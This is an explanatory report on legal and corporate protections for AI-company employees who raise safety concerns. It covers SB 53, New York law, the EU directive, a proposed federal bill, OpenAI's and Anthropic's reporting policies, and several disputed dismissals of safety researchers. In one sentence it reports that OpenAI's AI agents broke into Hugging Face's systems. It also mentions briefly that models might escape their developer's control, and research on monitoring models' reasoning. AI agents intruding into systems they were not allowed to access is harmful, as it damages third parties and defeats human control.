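Companies object that employees would expose trade secrets. Federal law already allows a person to give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this to reports of serious dangers with little harm to companies, as long as the official kept the secret. Disclosing a secret to the public does more harm because competitors learn it too. Many warnings, however, can be made without revealing secrets, such as a warning that a company ran only 70 of the 200 tasks it promised.

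The security objection is stronger, because an evaluator who published her test tasks, or described where a model's safeguards fail, could help someone build a weapon. No failure of an internal process would justify that, so a right to warn should exclude such details from public statements and let employees give them only to officials who can store them safely. Even revealing that a company skipped a test might encourage someone to try using the model to build a weapon, so employees have a reason to warn a regulator before the launch, while the company can still finish the test.

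Employees will also raise false alarms. Suppose 100 employees have serious concerns in a year and ten of them are right. If all 100 go public, there are 90 false alarms. Now suppose they must first go to an independent reviewer, who gets eight of the ten real problems fixed and persuades 80 of the 90 mistaken employees that they are wrong. The other 12 employees can still go public. If they all do, the number of false alarms falls from 90 to ten, but only two of the 12 warnings are correct. Requiring internal review first protects companies from most of the harm of false alarms, but the public still needs somebody who can check the remaining warnings.

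Publicity also creates problems. An employee may go public to get attention or to win an argument about strategy that she lost inside the company. The colleague she accuses may be unable to defend himself without revealing confidential information. Executives may respond by showing test results to fewer people, which would make problems harder to notice. Protecting only statements about risk would exclude some grievances but not all, because a person can have both a grievance and a valid safety concern.

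Much of the disagreement is about who decides that other processes "have failed". If the employee decides, the company can't be sure it has done enough, but the right is worthless if the company decides. A deadline would avoid most of this argument. For example, an employee could be free to go further if an independent reviewer had not answered her in writing within five working days, or by the day before the launch. She would still need a rule for answers she thought were evasive.

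### What California's SB 53 protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects some employees who take concerns to their company or the government, but it does not create a right to warn the public. It also requires developers to be more open about how they manage risk.

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. In late January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies have probably crossed the thresholds since. But companies seldom publish how much computing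 power they use, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her employer.

Its special protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and some thefts of a model's weights. Courts may have to decide whether the definition covers only a few members of a safety team or extends as far as everyone who works on information security.

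A covered employee can report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. She can also report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if they break no law. In either case, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

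- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does. Dangers from information already publicly available elsewhere in a similar form do not count either.

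The employee can take her report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not retaliate against her for reporting or use a contract to prevent her from doing so. The law doesn't protect reports to journalists or the public, so a company could still ask someone like Kokotajlo not to criticize it publicly, as long as the agreement let him make the reports the law protects.

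Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Each month, the developer must update the employee who made a report on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

The channel has to be "reasonable", but the law does not specify who should run it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief.

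If the company retaliates, a covered employee can sue under the same contributing-factor test as nuclear and aviation workers. The court can make the company pay her legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must do so if she shows reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. When considering an order, the court must take into account whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. John Barnett, who waited more than seven years for a hearing on his complaint against Boeing, had no comparable relief.

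The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's revenue. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to $1 million per violation.

### The ten-day release case in California

Suppose the evaluator works in California for a large frontier developer. Her job is to assess biological-weapons risks, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. But she knows only that the test is incomplete, not that the model is dangerous. A company lawyer could argue that 130 missing tasks are a gap in the evidence and not a "specific and substantial danger".

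She has a better argument under the transparency rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Her company promised the full test in its published safety policy. If that policy is its framework, launching after 70 tasks would break the law. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. If that summary reports no significant danger without mentioning the missing tasks, it may be materially misleading, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

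On the first of the ten days, the company could still finish the test, so its lawyers might respond that she reported a violation before there was one. She should describe what has already happened, such as the decision to drop the specialists' phase, as well as what she expects at the launch.

An engineer on another team who hears about the shortened test is probably not a covered employee. He can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of lawbreaking. Neither law covers a contractor who helped run the test. If she works full-time for the company on a long contract, she could try to persuade a court that she is an employee.

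| | Evaluator | Engineer on another team | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Yes, with reasonable cause | Only if a court reads "covered employee" broadly | No |
| Can report that the company broke its published framework | Yes | Yes, under the general law | Only if a court treats her as an employee |
| Has a right to the anonymous channel | Yes | Unclear | No |

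Much of the employees' protection therefore depends on how the company writes its framework. If the company promises to test on 200 tasks, any employee can report a shortfall, but hardly anyone can show that it broke a promise of "appropriate testing". A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could reduce what its employees can safely report by making its promises vaguer.

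The anonymous channel would also be too slow for this launch if the company did only what the law requires. The first monthly update could arrive almost three weeks after the release, and directors might not see the report for three months. The Attorney General could read an evaluator's report on the second day and sue for a penalty over a violation. But the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

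### Critics, defenders and the first year

To address opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). Among other changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law defines covered employees too narrowly and lacks a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies.

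Ganz and Koch's more basic criticism, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, is that a company must summarize its risk assessments but does not have to tell the state about a specific danger from a released model until somebody has been harmed. Until then, the duty to speak falls in practice on a few employees who may lose their careers. Legislators also removed protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can still stop those organizations from telling a regulator that a company ignored their findings.

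The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is hard to defend. Nobody can say before a release whether a model might contribute to 40 deaths or 60, and an employee who is unsure whether the law protects her may decide not to report. The case for limiting the protection to risk staff is stronger, because they are best placed to judge a danger. But the study of two million hotline reports found that companies substantiated secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones, so people further from a problem can also be useful witnesses.

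Defenders of SB 53 see it as a large improvement on what came before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the law but concludes that it significantly increases the number of safety problems employees can report. Before 2026, a company could mislead the public about its safety framework without necessarily breaking any law that its employees could cite.

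There is almost no public evidence on how the protections have worked in their first year. The Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated information about employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the first year mainly as a period for deciding how to carry out the law, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

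Employees may not trust the state to understand what they report. In an AIWI survey that Ganz and Koch cite, none of the respondents from leading AI companies was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. AIWI is a whistleblower charity that Koch founded, and people who answer its survey may be unusually distrustful. Still, an office that could not tell whether 70 tasks were enough would be unable to make use of a bioweapons report. The Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

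### New York's general law

New York's general whistleblower law, which the state broadened in 2022, does not mention AI but protects more people in one respect. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It applies in every industry and includes former employees and individual contractors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough, so the danger does not have to threaten 50 people.

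If the ten-day release took place in New York, the evaluator, the engineer and the contractor could all report it. They would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body, though the law makes exceptions, including for some imminent dangers. They would also need to show that they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, which would still be a problem for the evaluator, who has only an incomplete test.

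### European protection

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and data protection. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. An employee may go directly to the authorities. If she reports internally, the company must acknowledge the report within seven days and, within three months, tell her what it is doing about it. If she later suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for justified reasons unrelated to the report.

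As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. Before that date, an AI employee had to connect her concern to an area the Directive already covered. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, among other duties. An evaluator in Paris could therefore argue that a company breached its duty to evaluate the model by dropping the specialists' phase.

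In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules, mainly those on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The Directive works through national laws, so an employee needs advice on how her own country has implemented it.

The Directive comes closer than any US law to the letter's fourth principle. It protects someone who goes public if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem. But she must be reporting a breach of EU law, not merely a danger.

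The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch suggest that US employees might use it if they have no expert alternative at home. That could be risky for an evaluator in San Francisco, because California's SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General and federal authorities but does not mention foreign authorities. She would be safer if she also reported to a recipient that California law names.

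### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

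The bill would protect reports about violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and an employee would only have to reasonably believe that she was reporting such a failure.

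Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. Under the current wording, an employee has to believe both that there is a danger and that the company has handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost any reaction as a defense. In the ten-day case, the executive might ask a deputy to look at the evaluator's note and then argue that he had responded. The wording has a sensible purpose if its drafters meant to give companies a chance to fix a problem before an employee goes to the government. But the bill also applies to internal reports, and an employee's first report to her manager may come before the company has had a chance to respond. Congress could provide that chance more clearly by setting a short deadline for the company to answer.

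An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill would also stop companies from forcing her into arbitration, a private procedure that many employment contracts require instead of a lawsuit. SB 53 has no such rule, and federal law generally prevents states from banning arbitration clauses.

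The bill gives employees three years, and in some cases more, to bring a court case. But they must first complain to the Labor Department under the aviation statute's procedure, which has a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the longer limit might lose her claim.

The bill does not make clear whether "back pay" includes stock, so an employee deciding whether to report cannot know whether a court would count it. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which Anthropic engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose the evaluator earns a salary of $250,000 in addition to her $2 million grant, which vests over four years, and wins her case two years after her dismissal. If she had no other income, doubling her lost salary would give her $1 million before interest. She would also have vested $1 million in stock over those two years, and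 if the court counted and doubled that too, she would receive $3 million.

The group proposes several other changes, which concern the other ways a company can put pressure on an employee:

- Outside evaluators often test a model under a partnership, with no contract or pay from the developer. The bill may not protect them from the developer, so it should cover anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement.
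- An employee on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job. She should be able to stay and work while her case continues.
- Courts should be able to protect an employee's position during the case, as they can in California.
- The bill prevents contracts from waiving employees' rights, but a worried employee may obey an invalid contract anyway. Congress should forbid companies to use agreements that discourage protected reports, as the SEC already does for reports about securities violations.

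They also want the bill to protect public warnings that contain no classified information, if other channels have failed or a danger is imminent. This protection would be new in US law. All four authors work or have worked for organizations that promote whistleblowing in AI, and some of them also wrote the criticisms of SB 53. Their reading of the texts is careful, but AI companies would probably weigh the drawbacks of these proposals differently.

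The bill would still give AI employees more protection than federal law does now. The table compares it with the laws already in force.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's general law | EU Directive with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only, for covered employees | Substantial and specific dangers | No | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
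| Individual contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General and federal authorities | Public bodies | National authorities and the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Warnings to the public | No | No | Under strict conditions | No |
| Main help after retaliation | Temporary court order, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages | Employer must justify the harm, and national law sets the remedies | Reinstatement and double back pay |

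### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee and had received no vote by May 2026, according to Bill Sponsor. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted a nearly identical text as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments that senators submitted around the same time. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later but had not adopted it.

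By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment could still become law if the two chambers include it in their final text. Otherwise, it and Grassley's original bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Grassley would have to reintroduce his bill. AI employees should check that either measure has become law before relying on it.

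*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, June 2026) is much broader, covering subjects from cybersecurity to employment forecasts. It is a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Sayidali and colleagues welcome its whistleblower protections "to an extent" but consider Grassley's bill stronger.

The draft could also weaken protection that employees already have. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports on a federal draft, apparently this one, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would leave general state laws in force, so the general whistleblower laws in New York and California would probably survive, but California's protects only reports of lawbreaking. If Congress suspended the rule that a developer must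 follow its published framework, a California engineer who reported the missing 130 tasks might no longer be reporting a violation of any state law. He would then depend on whatever protection Congress provided instead.

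## What AI companies have adopted, and what happened when employees spoke up

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, and California's SB 53 lets each company design its own channel. An employee with a deployment safety concern therefore depends largely on her company's policy and whether the company follows it. Of five leading developers, OpenAI has published a full policy and Anthropic has published part of one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none by January 2026.

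### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It distinguishes misconduct (breaking the law or company policy) from an "AI safety concern" (any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society). An employee can therefore report a danger without accusing anyone of misconduct.

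OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns with their colleagues first. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance runs. Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, and OpenAI promises that it cannot see the technical data that would identify them.

The two kinds of report then get quite different treatment.

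| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline |
| Conflicts of interest | Checked before anyone gets the case | No stated check |
| Work on the case | An investigator collects documents and interviews people | Compliance reviews it with subject matter experts, but not as a formal investigation |
| Possible escalation | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
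| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | Notice when the review ends |

A concern that a model could help someone build a weapon therefore comes with fewer guarantees than a complaint about expense fraud. OpenAI has a reason for this, since most safety concerns are technical disagreements and formally investigating each one would make colleagues feel accused. But the evaluator in the ten-day release case needs a deadline much more than someone reporting last year's expense fraud does.

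Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This helps the evaluator at first, because the launch summary did not mention the 130 missing tasks, and Compliance could have it corrected in a day. But if the executive then replied that he knew about the missing tasks and still wanted to launch, Compliance could close the case as a business decision made by the right people, without anyone having to judge whether 70 tasks were enough.

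She could instead report the shortened test as misconduct, since OpenAI's definition includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. She would then get a better procedure, with a conflict check and a real investigation, but she would have to accuse her colleague of breaking a rule on purpose when she knows only that he stopped early.

The policy also gives her no right to reach directors, because Compliance decides what to escalate. She may go to outside authorities such as Congress or the California Attorney General without telling OpenAI. But a private safety organization is not an authority, and OpenAI lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

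### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own safety policy

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Employees and directors can report under the published policy, and research partners and outside evaluators apparently can too.

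Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, the hotline vendor, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about his behavior go to the president, Daniela Amodei.

The evaluator's complaint would fit this channel well, because her company promised the full test in its published safety policy. Her report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who, under the scaling policy then in force, decided with the chief executive whether a model was safe enough to release. On the first day, it would reach someone able to delay the launch, which is faster than anything OpenAI promises. But he might already have approved the release, and a report about a colleague's shortened test would not obviously count as a report about him. His substitute, another founder, is the chief executive's sister.

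In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that the officer would regularly brief the board on serious cases and that no non-disparagement agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. A few months earlier, a founder had admitted that some of the company's past agreements were unclear on this point, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise such a concern.

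### The published policies at each decision point

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Compliance, anonymously if the reporter prefers | Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if the reporter prefers |
| If the recipient is the subject | No rule for safety concerns | The president receives the report |
| Assessment and investigation | Compliance, with subject matter experts | The company promises to investigate, starting with the officer |
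| Deployment decision | No effect unless Compliance escalates and someone acts | The officer is one of the two people who decide |
| Treatment of the person | Retaliation forbidden, with dismissal as a possible penalty | Retaliation forbidden |
| Published results | None | None on a regular basis, though the company has promised internal and external reviews |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have good policies that they haven't published, but someone choosing between job offers can't compare those. As listed companies, Meta and Google's parent must at least have a channel for accounting complaints to reach directors.

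Much less is known about how the channels work in practice. OpenAI does not publish how many safety concerns Compliance receives, how many reach directors, or whether any has delayed a release. During a review with the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its channel.

### How outside groups rate the companies

AIWI, the whistleblower charity, and a group of legal and governance experts reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. They sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment, found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI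 company.

Most of the remaining gaps concern independence. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and executives. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal. Outside Europe, the policy does not promise to ask for her consent before revealing her identity. AIWI also found no mention of several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors, although OpenAI may do these without saying so.

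AIWI had complained about silence after a report, and it praised OpenAI's new deadlines of two and 30 days as an answer. That praise was too generous, because the deadlines are in the policy's section on misconduct.

AIWI ranks companies by transparency, with Level 1 for publishing a policy and Level 2 for also publishing data on its use and outcomes. In December 2025, no AI company had reached Level 2. AIWI thought Anthropic was the most likely to do so, and credited it with being the first to publish a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. There was some regulatory pressure, because SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later, but the law does not require companies to publish these policies.

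AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they take a high-stakes concern to their company. It cites a figure that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. That share may be high partly because most people report internally first, as three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients did. If three-quarters of all reporters did so, they would still suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of the others (0.95/0.75 against 0.05/0.25). This multiple is only a rough guide because the two figures describe different groups. A higher rate for internal reporters is plausible, since managers cannot retaliate over a report they don't know about.

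The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gives AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assigns the grades using about three dozen indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The governance indicators include whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI no better than a D.

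These grades cover a company's safety practices as a whole, so a C+ is not a grade for the hotline alone. The two assessments also overlap, because AIWI checked OpenAI's policy against information gathered for the index.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company fired him in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

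Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview two months later. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and technical secrets from foreign spies, and that he sent it to the board after a major security incident. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes him saying he got "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". He said the company questioned him about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty before firing him.

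By his account, the leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after taking out anything he thought sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides accept that he raised security concerns and that the company dismissed him over an alleged leak. They disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether the memo contributed to the decision. The alleged leak and the memo could both have contributed. If the memo did, the contributing-factor test would have required OpenAI to prove that it would have fired him without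 it.

If it happened as he described, the warning is more worrying than the dismissal. The memo reached directors, but human resources could still discipline him for sending it. The warning may have been about the memo's content, since he says human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Even so, an employee who hears the story will probably conclude that writing to the board is dangerous.

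### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. According to a summary of the report by the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issues she had raised.

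No one disputes that she objected to the plan and that OpenAI fired her. Everything else depends on an investigation that nobody outside the company has seen. Opposing a product does not make a manager immune from discipline, and a company has to take a colleague's discrimination complaint seriously. But such a complaint would also be a convenient reason to remove a senior critic, and the timing fits both explanations.

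The law might not have helped her much even if the critics are right. Harm from erotic chatbots would hardly count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have needed to connect her objection to a violation of an existing law.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, became public on October 1, 2026. Earlier, in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gave two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. On September 12, Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

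Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. He and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

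All three had spoken openly about risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a September 10 post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. A day later, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so; less than three weeks after that, he no longer worked there.

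In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to keep that secret, because such details could help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organization that received it.

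### The researchers' reply

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8. It answers a different allegation against each of the three writers.

- **Korbak** had tried to follow OpenAI's policies for working with outsiders, which the company was still developing during an investigation without precedent. He added in a post that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing.
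- **Balesni** had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared materials. He had discussed his work on monitorability with directors and top executives, and believed that senior people supported it. He says that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations.
- **Wang** had received access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

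They denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, which they said had damaged their work. They had also heard a rumor about a memo meant for the board, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

The letter ended by asking OpenAI to stop developments that make models harder to monitor, state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

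### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for speaking up. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

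OpenAI gave its fullest reply in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told NPR that the three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

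In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not connect it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. This account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told in person. He may have misunderstood, the manager may have given only part of the reason, or the company may have changed its explanation. A written statement of reasons would have prevented this uncertainty.

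| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they share information with outsiders? | Yes, as part of their jobs | Yes, and improperly |
| Were the rules clear? | No, the company was still writing some of them | Yes |
| Was it a single lapse? | They deny any deliberate breach | No, they broke policies more than once |
| Why did the company fire them? | For putting safety first, or for working closely with outside groups | For mishandling sensitive information |

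The first row leaves out Wang, whose dispute is about e-mail. By her own account, she opened a message she should not have seen, so her case depends on whether she opened it by accident and whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for doing the same.

Outsiders cannot tell which version is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings or the rules it believes the three broke. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect the privacy of the people involved, and repeating the details of a leak could make it worse. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold the details from the three themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

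The researchers' account has gaps too. They had an interest in describing their conduct as normal, and people who share information in good faith can still share too much. Balesni believed he had removed the sensitive details, and Aschenbrenner believed the same about his document in 2024. In both cases, the employee decided what was safe to send and the company later disagreed. If OpenAI had required a named person to approve each document before it went out, both sides would now have a record of what was approved.

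### Why talking to outside evaluators is legally risky

The three probably have little legal protection if OpenAI fired them for what they told an outside organization. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, explained that California does not protect employees who disclose information to private third parties, and he doubted that it should. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect such disclosures either.

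Social media posts about the end of humanity are not protected disclosures, so the three would have a better case if they could show that an earlier internal report contributed to their dismissal. They say that they could raise concerns and disagree openly at OpenAI, but they have not publicly identified such a report.

The critics' main argument is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch (2026) makes this argument in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and points out that OpenAI had signed a voluntary safety accord two days before the dismissals became public. One of the accord's commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

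This overstates the contradiction. A company can promise evaluators wide access and still insist on controlling what each employee sends them, as a bank does with its auditors. The criticism is stronger in Korbak's case, because dealing with METR was his job. Anyone who takes over that job now has to guess how frank to be, and an evaluator who gets only cautious answers will find less.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It needs the companies' cooperation to examine their models, so it has good reason to stay out of an employment dispute, and employees cannot count on an outside evaluator to defend them. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators.

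### Whether the dismissals silenced other employees

Korbak and colleagues claimed that the dismissals and the rumors about them had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

No survey of OpenAI's staff is available to test this, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses to the mood at the company. There is some evidence that criticism alone did not put employees' jobs at risk. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favor of pacing AI development, and there has been no report of OpenAI dismissing them in large numbers.

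The claim is still plausible, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Even if the company was entirely right and all three had seriously broken its rules, their colleagues would know only that three outspoken safety researchers had left at the same time, one of them escorted out by a security guard, for reasons the company would not specify. A sensible employee might then stop answering METR's e-mails. The earlier research on silence suggests that people keep quiet for much weaker reasons than this.

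OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing its rules for sharing information with evaluators, as requested in the letter. The company agreed with the recommendations but does not appear to have issued a revised policy by early December. The three do not appear to have sued. Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency.

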